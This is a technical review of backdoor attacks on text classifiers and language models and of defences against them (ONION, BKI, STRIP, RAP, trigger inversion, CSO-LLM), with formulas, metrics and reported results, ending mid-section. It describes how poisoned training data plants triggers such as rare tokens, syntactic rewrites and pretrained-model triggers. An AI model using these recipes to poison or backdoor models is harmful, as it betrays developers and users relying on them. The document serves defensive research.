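# Backdoor defences beyond two-class text: many classes, images with text, and generated summaries

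## Text backdoors and the defences built for classifiers

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose. The model works as its users expect on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Researchers first demonstrated the attack in 2017 on image classifiers, including one that classified a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. Attacks on text came later, and most of the defences for text come from work on classifiers, which assign each input a label from a fixed list.

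A developer might build a classifier that labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". The developer starts with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and fine-tunes it by training it further on labelled reviews. An attacker has slipped extra reviews into the training set. To make each one, the attacker took a positive review, inserted the meaningless token "cf" somewhere in it and changed the label to "negative". The finished model still classifies ordinary reviews well, but it labels any review containing "cf" negative, even if the rest is full of praise. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the attack with the same token and label.

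In this example "cf" is the trigger and "negative" is the target label. The attacker needs no special training procedure. Ordinary training on the mixed data already minimises the sum

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}\big[L(f(x;\theta),\,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x^*,t)\in D_{\text{poison}}}\big[L(f(x^*;\theta),\,t)\big]$$

where $f$ is the model, $\theta$ its weights, $L$ the penalty for a wrong answer, $x^*$ a review with the trigger in it and $t$ the target label. The left-hand term keeps the model accurate on ordinary reviews, and the right-hand term ties the trigger to the target.

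Three ratios describe the attack: the poisoning rate, the clean accuracy (CA) and the attack success rate (ASR).

$$\text{poisoning rate}=\frac{n_{\text{poisoned}}}{n_{\text{training}}}\qquad \text{CA}=\frac{\#\{i: f(x_i)=y_i\}}{N}\qquad \text{ASR}=\frac{\#\{j: f(x^*_j)=t,\; y_j\neq t\}}{\#\{j: y_j\neq t\}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of untriggered test examples and $y$ is the true label. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (Chen and Dai, 2020) defines the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, while most other work divides by the number of all training examples. The difference is negligible with 500 poisoned reviews and 25,000 clean ones, but a rate of 20% under the usual definition is 25% under Chen and Dai's.

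The denominator of the attack success rate matters more. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) inserts the trigger only into test examples whose true label is not the target, as the formula above requires. Without that condition, even a clean classifier that labels every review correctly would score 50% on a balanced two-class test set, because half the reviews already have the target label, negative.

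Clean accuracy reveals almost nothing about whether a model has a backdoor. On SST-2, a standard set of single sentences from film reviews, Qi and colleagues measured 92.20% for an untouched BERT and 90.88% for a BERT with a rare-word backdoor, whose attack success rate was 100%. An attacker doesn't need much data either. Chen and Dai reached success rates between 98% and 99.8% with a poisoning rate of 2% on full-length reviews, and two of their six backdoored models were slightly more accurate than the clean one.

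### Who controls the data, the model and the queries

Sheng, Han and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing*, distinguish two kinds of attacker. The first publishes poisoned data and waits for somebody to train on it. The second controls the training and hands over a finished model, and so can alter the loss function and the weights as well as the data. Fine-tuning a suspect model on clean data is weak protection. In the *Hidden Killer* experiments, a rare-word trigger still worked 99.89% of the time after this fine-tuning.

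Defenders also differ in what they have access to. A company that trains its own classifier has the training data and can retrain. A company that downloads a classifier has the weights and perhaps a few hundred clean examples of its own. A customer of an online service can only send inputs and read outputs, which may or may not include a probability for each label.

Inspecting models after training, the middle case, has attracted the most public money. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarise a multi-year programme that concentrated on this approach, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. They explain the focus by noting that organisations often take models from vendors and public repositories and can see little or none of the training data.

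### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a rare token such as "cf", "mn" or "bb", which hardly ever appears in ordinary text and so rarely activates the backdoor by accident. An ordinary word can also be a trigger. *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (Omar, 2023) recounts an attack in which adding the word "screenplay" to a scathing review changed the classifier's label to positive, with 95% confidence. A whole sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie", is easier to pass off as natural writing.

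A syntactic trigger is an unusual sentence structure, with no fixed words added. The attacker paraphrases the text to fit it, so that "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". A writing style can also be the trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites text in the style of the Bible or of poetry and succeeds more than 90% of the time. In large language models, the trigger can also be in the prompt, meaning the instruction or template around the user's text.

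Attackers can also combine triggers. Some backdoors activate only if several chosen words all appear. *Turn the Combination Lock* (2021) uses a learned combination of word substitutions, and *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) combines two triggers.

People are bad at spotting the subtler triggers. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 triggered sentences with 160 ordinary ones and asked annotators to pick out the machine-altered ones. On the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100, the annotators reached 72.5 for inserted words and 86.8 for inserted sentences, but only 9.9 for the syntactic trigger. A simple classifier using BERT's internal state, however, identified the syntactic paraphrases with 96.58% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for an older type of network. The attack also worked better on BERT.

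### Cleaning the input before the model reads it

The obvious remedy for "cf" is to delete it. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, automate this with a second language model, GPT-2, which supplies a perplexity for any sentence: a number that is low for fluent text and high for text the model finds improbable. For a sentence of $n$ words ONION computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole, then removes each word $w_i$ in turn and computes the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains. The word's suspicion score is

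$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

and ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold. The defender tunes the threshold on clean text, or sets it to zero if there is none. What is left of the sentence then goes to the classifier.

In "Jagger the actor is someone you want to tq see again", the trigger "tq" scores 211.49 and "Jagger" scores 85.85, so ONION deletes both. No threshold could separate triggers from harmless words perfectly, because the trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in one review and the harmless word "soccer" scored 86.90 in another. Deleting a harmless word rarely matters for sentiment classification, since a review is just as favourable without the word "soccer". Across the attacks that Qi and colleagues tested, ONION lowered success rates by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about one point.

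In their breakdown for BERT, ONION missed the trigger in 222 of 912 triggered reviews, and the attack succeeded on all 222. ONION removed the trigger from the other 690, but the model still gave the target label to 18% of them. Part of that 18% is ordinary error, since the same model misclassified about one clean review in ten.

ONION examines only the input, so it assumes nothing about the output. It assumes that the trigger is a word, that the word makes the sentence less fluent, and that the task can tolerate losing any other words ONION deletes. Each of these assumptions can fail. Against the syntactic trigger, ONION lowered the attack's success rate on BERT only from 98.18% to 98.02%. On toxic-comment detection, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) found in *RAP* that ONION deleted insults along with the triggers, because insults are also rare words. The offensive comments then passed as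 inoffensive, which was what the attacker wanted.

Evidence conflicts on how well ONION stops attacks that insert sentences. In the *Hidden Killer* tests on BERT, these attacks still succeeded 81% of the time on SST-2 and 37% on news topics after ONION was applied, while Yang and colleagues found that ONION let through more than 99% of sentence-triggered film and product reviews. Different set-ups probably explain much of this gap. *Hidden Killer* used triggers of a few words in fairly short texts, while Yang and colleagues used long neutral sentences in longer reviews, where removing any single word changes little.

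When no single word is the trigger, a defence can rewrite the whole input. Qi and colleagues tested back-translation, which uses Google's translation service to translate each review into Chinese and back into English before classification. On BERT, this cut the success rate of rare-word and sentence triggers from 100% to between 50% and 54%, but the syntactic trigger still succeeded 91.64% of the time. So they built a defence specifically against the syntactic trigger, in which a paraphrasing model rewrites every input into a very common structure, a plain subject and predicate. This lowered the syntactic trigger's success rate to 61.97%.

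Both kinds of rewriting substantially reduce accuracy. A clean BERT lost 7 points under back-translation and 10 under syntactic rewriting. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* reports ideal results for the two defences against syntactic triggers, which is hard to reconcile with the figures. The researchers who proposed the defences said the loss of accuracy was large enough to make them impractical. Like ONION, the defences don't require any particular form of output, only that the correct answer stays the same when the input is paraphrased.

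### Finding the poisoned training examples

A defender who has the training data can search it for signs of the attack. Chen and Dai's backdoor keyword identification (BKI) assumes that a trigger word has an unusually large effect on the model in many examples with the same label. They designed it for LSTMs, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary of it, the hidden state $h$.

BKI first trains a model on the suspect data and scores every word in every training example:

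$$f(w_i)=\lVert h_i-h_{i-1}\rVert_\infty+\lVert h_l-h'_{l,i}\rVert_\infty$$

The left-hand part is the largest change in any component of the hidden state when the model reads the word. The right-hand part compares the final hidden state $h_l$ with $h'_{l,i}$, the final state when the word is missing. The five highest-scoring words of each example become its keywords.

All keywords then go into a dictionary, with a separate entry for each pair of word and label. "Arrow" in examples labelled negative and "arrow" in examples labelled positive are two entries, so that innocent uses of a trigger word do not dilute its score. Each entry records the average score $\bar f$ and the number of examples $m$ that produced the keyword. BKI ranks the entries by

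$$g=\bar f\cdot\log_{10} m\cdot\log_{10}\frac{(\alpha n)^2}{m}$$

where $n$ is the size of the training set and $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the experiments. A keyword from a single example gets zero, whatever its importance, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The two logarithms together peak when the word is a keyword in a tenth of the training set, which keeps very common words from winning on frequency alone. The defender takes the top entry as the backdoor keyword, deletes every example that has it among its keywords, and trains a new model on the rest.

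On 24 poisoned datasets, BKI found at least 91% of the poisoned examples, and more than 90% of the examples it removed were poisoned. Qi and colleagues got much weaker results on SST-2, where BKI lowered attack success rates by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 44 for ONION. One reason may be that their rare-word attacks used several trigger tokens, while BKI removes the examples for a single keyword. This cannot fully explain the weaker results, because BKI did no better in the same comparison against one fixed trigger sentence. BKI needs a label for each example so that it can group keywords by label, and it assumes that the attacker planted only one backdoor.

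### Perturbing the input and watching the prediction

A defender can treat a prediction as suspicious if it survives heavy damage to the input, because a strong trigger works even when the surrounding text is meaningless. Yang and colleagues inserted the trigger "cf" into strings of 200 random words, and a backdoored model still gave the target label for 99.56% of them. An ordinary review damaged that heavily would lose its meaning, and the model's confidence would fall.

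STRIP, from Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, applies this to images. It makes $N$ copies of the input, blends a different clean image into each, and runs the model on all of them. With $M$ labels, and $y_{n,i}$ the probability of label $i$ for copy $n$, the score is the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

A two-label prediction of 99% against 1% has an entropy of 0.08, and one of 60% against 40% has 0.97. The defender scores some clean inputs, picks a false rejection rate (the share of clean inputs the system may flag by mistake), and sets the boundary at that percentile of their scores. The system flags any input that scores below the boundary as triggered. The false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs it fails to flag.

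Gao and colleagues describe the score as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures something slightly different, the average uncertainty of the prediction for each copy. Confident predictions that differ between copies would therefore look just as suspicious as confident predictions that agree.

Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, adapted STRIP to text by replacing a fraction of the words in each copy of an input. They reported an average false acceptance rate of 1.1% at a false rejection rate of 3%. But the replaced words can include the trigger. When Yang and colleagues used a single trigger word or sentence per review and allowed 1% false rejections, STRIP missed 1% to 48% of triggered inputs, depending on the attack and the dataset. STRIP's inventors conceded that a trigger that works only on inputs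 from certain classes completely undermines the method's premise.

RAP, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, replaces the random damage with one carefully prepared word. The defender names a label to protect, which in the running example would be "negative", and picks a rare word $\hat t$ of their own. They then adjust that word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and leave every other weight alone. If $\delta(x)$ is the drop in the probability of the protected label when $\hat t$ joins the review $x$, the adjustment minimises

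$$\mathbb{E}_x\big\{\lambda\,[c_{\text{low}}-\delta(x)]^+ + [\delta(x)-c_{\text{up}}]^+\big\}$$

over clean reviews with that label, where $[a]^+$ is $a$ if positive and zero otherwise, and $\lambda$ weighs the two parts. The drop should be at least $c_{\text{low}}$, for instance 0.1, so that clean reviews react. It should not exceed $c_{\text{up}}$, because too strong a word would shake triggered reviews as well.

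When the model later labels a review "negative", the defender adds the prepared word and runs the model again. If the probability hardly changes, RAP flags the review. At a false rejection rate of about 1%, its false acceptance rate was at most 1.35% on film and product reviews. On toxic comments the worst result was 9.67%, still far below the worst results of STRIP and ONION. RAP needs only two predictions per input, while STRIP needs $N+1$ and ONION needs a perplexity calculation for every word. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond, and likely would, by training the model so that adding the word hardly changes the probability on clean inputs either.

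STRIP needs a probability for every label, while RAP needs the probability of only one. To use RAP, the defender has to choose that label in advance or prepare a separate word for each label.

### Searching for the trigger itself

Defenders use trigger inversion to check a model before anyone uses it. The best-known version, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues), is for image classifiers. For each label, the defender searches for the smallest pattern that, stamped on clean inputs, pushes them all to that label. The search minimises the model's loss for that label plus a penalty on the pattern's size. A small patch is enough for a backdoored label because the backdoor provides a shortcut, while the pattern for any other label has to be large enough to overwrite most of what the image shows. The defender therefore suspects any label whose pattern is far smaller than the median, though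 the median is of little use when there are only two labels.

In the film-review case, the defender would search for a short string of tokens that makes the classifier label positive reviews negative, ideally finding "cf". This search is harder with text than with images because tokens are discrete, so the defender cannot adjust a candidate trigger in small steps. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, argue that earlier methods miss triggers such as a change of image style because they assume a fixed pattern in the input. Text triggers pose a similar problem. According to *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), existing inversion methods can recover synonym substitutions, but a paraphrase trigger requires the defender to construct a whole text generator.

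Reese and colleagues judge inversion arguably the most successful approach in IARPA's competitive rounds, particularly as the models grew. They warn that the search takes a lot of computation, and that finding a small pattern does not prove anyone planted it, because models can pick up exploitable shortcuts from clean data. Even after a backdoor is found, they call removing it an unsolved problem. They consider traditional detection infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible inputs and the trigger may be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

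Inversion assumes that the possible outputs are a list of labels short enough to search one by one, but an attacker who wants a text generator to produce a particular sentence has not chosen it from such a list.

### Limiting what training can learn

Moderate fitting defends against backdoors by limiting training. During fine-tuning, a language model tends to learn the broad patterns of the task early, such as the link between praise and the label "positive", and rarer regularities later, such as the link between "cf" and "negative". The defender tries to train the model enough to learn the first kind but not the second, using fewer passes over the data, a lower learning rate or fewer adjustable weights. A common way to adjust fewer weights is LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains only two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, so that the model uses $W+AB$.

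Moderate fitting requires control of the training, so it does nothing for a model that arrives with its backdoor in place. It also depends on the trigger being the rarer pattern. That is plausible at the 2% poisoning rate of the BKI experiments, but the syntactic attack on BERT used 20%, which makes the trigger one of the main patterns in the data. Having few adjustable weights does not protect a model by itself, since the survey by Zhao and colleagues lists backdoor attacks that work through LoRA. However, moderate fitting requires nothing of the output except a training loss, which every fine-tuned model has.

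### What each defence needs from the output

A defence that never inspects the model's output should work unchanged on a summariser or an image-captioning model, though it may make the generated text worse. A defence that uses label probabilities needs a replacement for them, and a defence that searches through labels needs someone to supply candidate outputs.

| Defence | What the defender must hold | What it assumes about the output | Prediction for other tasks |
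|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | The input and a separate language model | Nothing | Runs unchanged; harmful where the output depends on rare words, such as names |
| Back-translation, syntactic rewriting | The input and a translation or paraphrasing model | Nothing | Runs unchanged; harmful where exact wording matters |
| BKI | The training data and a model trained on it | One label per training example | Needs another way to group examples |
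| STRIP | Query access with probabilities, and some clean inputs | A probability for each label | Needs a new measure of how much outputs vary |
| RAP | The weights, and clean examples of one label | A probability for a label named in advance | Needs a target that the defender can guess |
| Trigger inversion (Neural Cleanse) | The weights and some clean inputs | A list of labels to search | Slower with each added label; needs candidate outputs for free text |
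| Moderate fitting | Control of the training | Nothing beyond a training loss | Runs unchanged; may stop before the model has learned a harder task |

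## What more classes change

With two labels, a positive review has only one wrong label, so a backdoor can only turn it negative. With ten labels, every input has nine wrong ones, and the attacker can pick different ones for different inputs. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes this choice with a function $\phi$, where $\phi(y)$ is the label the attacker wants for a triggered input with true label $y$.

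In an all-to-one attack, $\phi(y)$ is the same label $t$ for every class. AG's News, a standard set of short news items, has four topics (world, sports, business and technology), and an all-to-one attacker might make the model label every triggered item "world". An all-to-all attack gives each class its own wrong label, such as the next one on the list, so world becomes sports, sports becomes business, business becomes technology, and technology becomes world. A one-to-one attack changes one class to one target, such as business to sports, and doesn't change the others.

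With two labels, the only all-to-all attack swaps them. With $K$ labels there are $(K-1)^K$ ways to give every class a wrong label, which is 81 for four labels and about 3.5 billion for ten.

An all-to-all attack therefore has no single target label to put into the usual formula for the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a tester measures how often triggered items from other classes come out as one particular label. On balanced ten-class data, a perfect shift-by-one attack sends just one of the nine other classes to that label. The tester would measure 11% and might conclude that the attack had mostly failed, although the model mislabels every triggered input. The formula has to follow $\phi$ instead:

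$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\#\{j: f(x^*_j)=\phi(y_j),\;\phi(y_j)\neq y_j\}}{\#\{j:\phi(y_j)\neq y_j\}}$$

A multi-trigger attack plants several triggers in one model. A single label still describes the attack if all the triggers share a target. If each has its own target, $\phi$ depends on the trigger too, and the average success rate over triggers can be low even when one trigger always works, because several others never do. Triggers planted together don't necessarily interfere with each other. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes language models with three triggers planted at once, all of which kept working.

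### Triggers planted before the labels exist

Ji, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, planted triggers in a pre-trained BERT before there were any task labels to target. The attacker publishes the model in a public repository, and a victim downloads it and fine-tunes it on a task the attacker knows nothing about.

A BERT classifier usually works from a single vector, the model's output for a special marker at the start of the text. Ji and colleagues trained BERT to output a preset vector $V$ at that marker whenever the text contained a given trigger, and otherwise to match the output of an untouched copy. The victim later adds a layer that turns the vector into a score for each label, $WV+B$. Triggered texts all reach that layer as nearly the same vector, so they all get the same label, which depends on the victim's fine-tuning.

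The attacker plants several triggers with different vectors to reach as many labels as possible. Reversing the sign of $V$ reverses the scores, apart from the constant $B$, so opposite vectors should tend to produce different labels. In the more successful of two schemes, the attacker split the vector into three blocks, filled each with either 1s or −1s, and used all eight combinations. Averaged over ten repetitions, the eight triggers covered 95% of the labels in AG's News (3.8 of four). They covered 90% of the labels in another four-class set and 67.8% in a nine-class set of YouTube data, where sixteen triggers raised the figure to 82%.

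Chance explains most of this coverage. If each trigger landed on a random label, eight triggers would cover $1-(3/4)^8=90\%$ of four labels on average and 61% of nine, and sixteen would cover 85% of nine. The arrangement of the vectors seems to matter less than the number of triggers, though a bad arrangement can reduce coverage. The other scheme covered only 75% of AG's News labels with nine triggers.

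The attacker can find out what each trigger does by querying the trained classifier. Ji and colleagues therefore replaced the usual success rate with the number of copies of a trigger needed to move a text to whatever label that trigger produces, so no target label has to be chosen in advance. Long, rare words such as "serendipity" needed 2.4 copies on average in Amazon reviews.

### The error floor

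A model without any backdoor still makes mistakes, and some of them happen to match the attacker's target. Suppose a clean model has accuracy $a$ on every class and its mistakes spread evenly over the $K-1$ wrong labels. It mislabels a share $1-a$ of the inputs from outside the target class, and one in $K-1$ of these mistakes lands on the target. Ordinary errors alone then give an attack success rate of

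$$\text{error floor}=\frac{1-a}{K-1}$$

| Labels $K$ | Accuracy $a$ | All mistakes | Error floor | Floor if the test includes target-class inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% | 3.3% | 25% |
| 10 | 70% | 30% | 3.3% | 10% |

The ten-class model makes six times as many mistakes as the two-class one but has a lower floor, because each mistake can be any of nine wrong labels. A success rate of 5% is therefore the best a defender can expect on the two-class model, while on the ten-class model it may mean that some of the backdoor remains. *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of 3.24% for its own defence on a ten-class task at 70.45% accuracy, where the formula gives 3.28%. Reaching the floor means only that the model no longer favours the target label, since it may still give another wrong label.

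The last column of the table applies to all-to-one attacks on balanced data. Popovic and colleagues keep inputs that already have the target label in their count and remark that this makes little difference, especially when the success rate is near 100%. It makes a large difference near zero, where a good defence should end up. A clean model then gives the target for a share

$$\frac{a}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{1-a}{K-1}=\frac{1}{K}$$

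of the inputs, however accurate it is.

Real mistakes are rarely spread so evenly. A news classifier is more likely to confuse business with technology than with sport. If half of the ten-class model's mistakes went to the target label, its floor would be 15%, not 3.3%. Two-class models can be uneven too. A model that is 95% accurate overall might mislabel 2% of positive reviews and 8% of negative ones, and the floor for the target "negative" would then be 2%. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) gave clean image classifiers pictures from outside their ten categories, and the classifiers assigned far more of them to some classes than to others.

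A tester can measure the floor by running the model on the same test inputs without the trigger. The floor is the share of inputs from other classes that the model labels as the target. This measurement uses the model's actual errors instead of assuming that errors are spread evenly. The tester should repeat it with each defence in place, because a defence that lowers accuracy usually raises the floor.

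A trigger's wording can change a clean model's output, and tests on untriggered inputs don't measure this effect. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained BERT on clean data and tested it on triggered text. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, it gave the target label for 8.92% of texts with a rare token, 25.46% of texts with the syntactic trigger and 79.45% of texts rewritten in the style of poetry. On AG's News, the figure for the syntactic trigger was only 6.02%.

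Shen and colleagues propose subtracting this figure from the backdoored model's success rate. This lowers the syntactic attack's score on SST-2 from 98.18% to 72.72 points, and the poetry attack's from 93.35% to 13.90. They suggest that clean scores are so high because rewriting can change a sentence's meaning, making the target label correct, and can also produce sentences unlike anything in the training data. Their test for unfamiliar text flagged 21.1% of the poetry sentences, so unfamiliarity can explain only part of the 79%.

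Researchers can use subtraction because they have a second model trained on clean data, but a company inspecting a downloaded model can't. An easier control is to insert a harmless phrase with no backdoor attached. In the three-trigger experiment of *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, the model still misclassified inputs containing such a phrase about 20% of the time.

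### Older defences on two and four classes

Zhao, Wu and colleagues ran the older text defences on SST-2, with "negative" as the target, and on AG's News, with "world" as the target. The table gives the success rates they measured for Qwen-3, an open language model from Alibaba with 8 billion weights, after a BadNets attack. The attack inserts rare tokens into 2% of the training data. The floors come from the formula above and the accuracy they measured with each defence in place.

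| Defence | SST-2 (2 classes): ASR | SST-2: floor | AG's News (4 classes): ASR | AG's News: floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.78% | 5.4% | 97.07% | 2.7% |
| ONION | 25.55% | 6.8% | 87.33% | 2.8% |
| Back-translation | 41.23% | 17.0% | 56.27% | 12.8% |
| Syntactic rewriting (SCPD) | 26.32% | 7.6% | 14.53% | 2.8% |
| BKI | 99.78% | 6.9% | 41.47% | 2.9% |
| Moderate fitting | 31.80% | 4.6% | 55.87% | 2.7% |

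None of the defences brings the attack success rate close to the floor on either dataset. ONION does much worse on news, and syntactic rewriting does better. Back-translation cuts accuracy on AG's News from 91.80% to 61.50%, so part of the attack success rate that remains is ordinary misclassification.

Some of these differences disappear with another model. On LLaMA-3.1, a model of the same size from Meta, back-translation did better on news than on reviews (21.07% against 40.02%), and so did moderate fitting (45.33% against 53.51%). BKI, which had seemed much better on news, left 94.93% there. Only two patterns clearly hold for both models. With LLaMA-3.1, ONION again did worse on news than on reviews (71.07% against about 26%), and syntactic rewriting again did better (20.13% against 28.84%).

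Even these two patterns may have little to do with the number of classes. News items are longer than the single sentences of SST-2, so one odd word changes their perplexity less, and they contain many names, which are also rare words. With Qwen-3, ONION reduced accuracy by 1.3 points on SST-2 but by only 0.3 on AG's News, which would be consistent with the filter deleting few words from the news items and leaving most triggers in place. Syntactic rewriting may work better on news because a clumsy paraphrase is more likely to preserve a news item's topic than a review's tone. To isolate the effect of the number of classes, an experimenter would have to keep the texts fixed and merge the labels, for instance by training one model on the four topics and another on "world" against everything else.

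### One search per label, then a comparison

Extra classes affect ONION and the rewriting defences only indirectly, but trigger inversion depends on the labels at every step. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, write the search for a text trigger $z$ as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_t(z)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y):\,y\neq t}\big[\text{CrossEntropy}(M(x\oplus z),\,t)\big]$$

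where $M$ is the model and $x\oplus z$ is the text with the candidate trigger attached. The target $t$ is part of the loss, so ten labels need ten searches if the attack is all-to-one. An all-to-all trigger sends only some of the other classes to any one label, so this pooled search can easily miss it. To cover one-to-one attacks as well, the defender would search each pair of source and target separately, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, count 90 such pairs for ten classes.

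The defender then looks for a label whose result differs markedly from the others. This cannot work with two labels, because both results are equally far from their median, whether the smallest patterns have sizes of 10 and 11 or 10 and 1,000. With three or four labels, the defender has slightly more information, but still a poor idea of what result is normal.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, avoid the comparison by testing each label separately. For every clean image of a class, they find the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel it, and then check how many other images of that class the same change also flips. The average share is the expected transferability, ET. For two random images, let $P_{MT}$ be the probability that each one's change flips the other, and $P_{NT}$ the probability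 that neither does. Then

$$\text{ET}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(P_{MT}-P_{NT})$$

In a clean classifier, a change tailored to one image seldom works on another, so $P_{NT}$ is the larger of the two and ET stays below one half. In a backdoored classifier, the smallest change tends to resemble the trigger, which works on nearly every image, so ET rises above one half. This threshold does not depend on the number of classes or on how many of them the attacker has chosen. However, the theory assumes that inputs vary continuously, which is true of pixels but not of words.

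Comparing labels also fails when the attacker has chosen all of them, because then none stands out. Berta and colleagues tested this on SODA, a detector that scores every class of an image classifier and looks for an outlier. Their backdoors were semantic: the trigger was a whole category of unrelated pictures, so that, for example, the model labelled fruit and vegetables "horse". They trained 14 clean and 14 poisoned models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured detection with Youden's J:

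$$J=\text{share of poisoned models detected}+\text{share of clean models passed}-1$$

Random guessing scores 0 on average and perfect detection scores 1. On ordinary models, SODA scored 0.07 with one class attacked and 0.14 with all ten, and with 28 models neither score is distinguishable from guessing. On models trained to resist small changes to image pixels, its score fell from 0.64 (23 correct verdicts out of 28) with one class attacked to 0.21 with all ten.

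Berta and colleagues' detector compares a suspect model with a set of clean reference models. The more classes an attacker alters, the less the suspect resembles the references, so the attack on all ten classes was easier to detect. In its best configurations, the detector scored 1.00 on both kinds of model. But it requires the clean training data and the exact training recipe, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have.

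For text, inversion is unreliable even when the attacker has only one target. Yan and colleagues tested two inversion detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, and one detector that classifies models by statistics of their weights. They planted the same backdoors with gentler or more aggressive training than usual. In 12 of 18 comparisons on two-class tasks, both changes made the backdoor harder to detect. In one case they examined closely, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 after gentle training and 0.6 after ordinary training, so a search could reach the right words and still reject them because of their high loss.

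### CSO-LLM: discounting what a class normally looks like

Another problem with text, which images share to a lesser degree, is that many ordinary words already push a model towards a label. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a detector to address this problem in language models that classify by choosing among $K$ one-token answers. The defender has the model and a few clean examples of each class, but no training data and no clean model for comparison.

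They started from the classification margin, which had worked for images. The idea is that a backdoored model is unusually confident about its target. For a candidate trigger $z$ and label $t$, the negative margin is

$$M_t(z)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,s):\,s\neq t}\big[p(s\mid x,z)-p(t\mid x,z)\big]$$

where the average runs over the clean examples $x$ whose true class $s$ is not $t$. A value of −1 means that $z$ moves every example to $t$ with complete confidence.

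To test the margin, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Flan-T5-small, a small Google language model, on film reviews. They left one copy clean and gave the other a backdoor that made it classify negative reviews as positive every time the phrase "Tell me seriously" appeared. The most negative margin for any three tokens was −0.9990 in the poisoned model and −0.9967 in the clean one.

The two values are so close because a clean model also has natural triggers, and the margin cannot go below −1. Adding "infectious thoroughly incontournable" to a negative review makes the clean model call it positive. In the poisoned model, "Tell me seriously" scored −0.9883 and ranked 1,892nd, behind strings of praise. One pair of models is weak evidence, but detection by margin alone also failed in the larger experiments. On the two main test sets, it flagged all ten clean models and never identified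 the right target in a poisoned one.

Excluding words typical of the target class would probably remove the trigger as well if the blacklist were based on the poisoned model's probabilities, because that model gives "seriously" on its own at least a 98% probability of being positive.

Class subspace orthogonalisation (CSO) penalises such words without needing a list of them. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) introduced it for image classifiers in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. They reasoned that an ordinary class's score comes only from its normal features, while part of a backdoored class's score comes from the trigger. They also reasoned that if the detector suppresses the normal features during the search, the scores of ordinary classes fall sharply but the trigger's contribution remains.

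For language models, let $v(x)$ be the vector that an internal layer produces at the end of the prompt. The penalty is the average cosine similarity between two movements, taken over all pairs of a clean example $x$ from outside class $t$ and a clean example $x'$ from inside it:

$$C_t(z)=\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[\cos\big(v(x,z)-v(x),\;v(x')-v(x)\big)\big]$$

The first movement is what the candidate trigger does to, say, a negative review $x$. The second leads from that review to an ordinary positive review $x'$. Praise moves the review in the ordinary direction, so its cosine is clearly positive. "Tell me seriously" reaches the positive label by another route, and its cosines cluster slightly below zero. The detector minimises the sum

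$$J_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda\,C_t(z)$$

For single tokens with $\lambda=50$, "Effective" scores $0.241+50\times0.327=16.6$ and "seriously" scores $0.798+50\times0.100=5.8$. "Effective" falls from 1st place to 2,354th, and "seriously" rises from 830th to 2nd.

The defender makes copies of the suspect model, plants a known backdoor in some of them, and picks the layer and $\lambda$ that find it best. One version of the search then works with real tokens. It keeps the 20 best candidates, extends each by one token in every possible order, and stops when the score hardly improves. A faster version uses gradient descent to build artificial token vectors, which can reveal a backdoor but not its wording.

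The number of classes determines how the detector reaches its verdict. The search leaves one margin per label. With five labels or more, the defender takes the largest margin $\mu^*$, fits a distribution $G$ to the others, and declares the model poisoned if

$$1-G(\mu^*)^{K-1}<0.05$$

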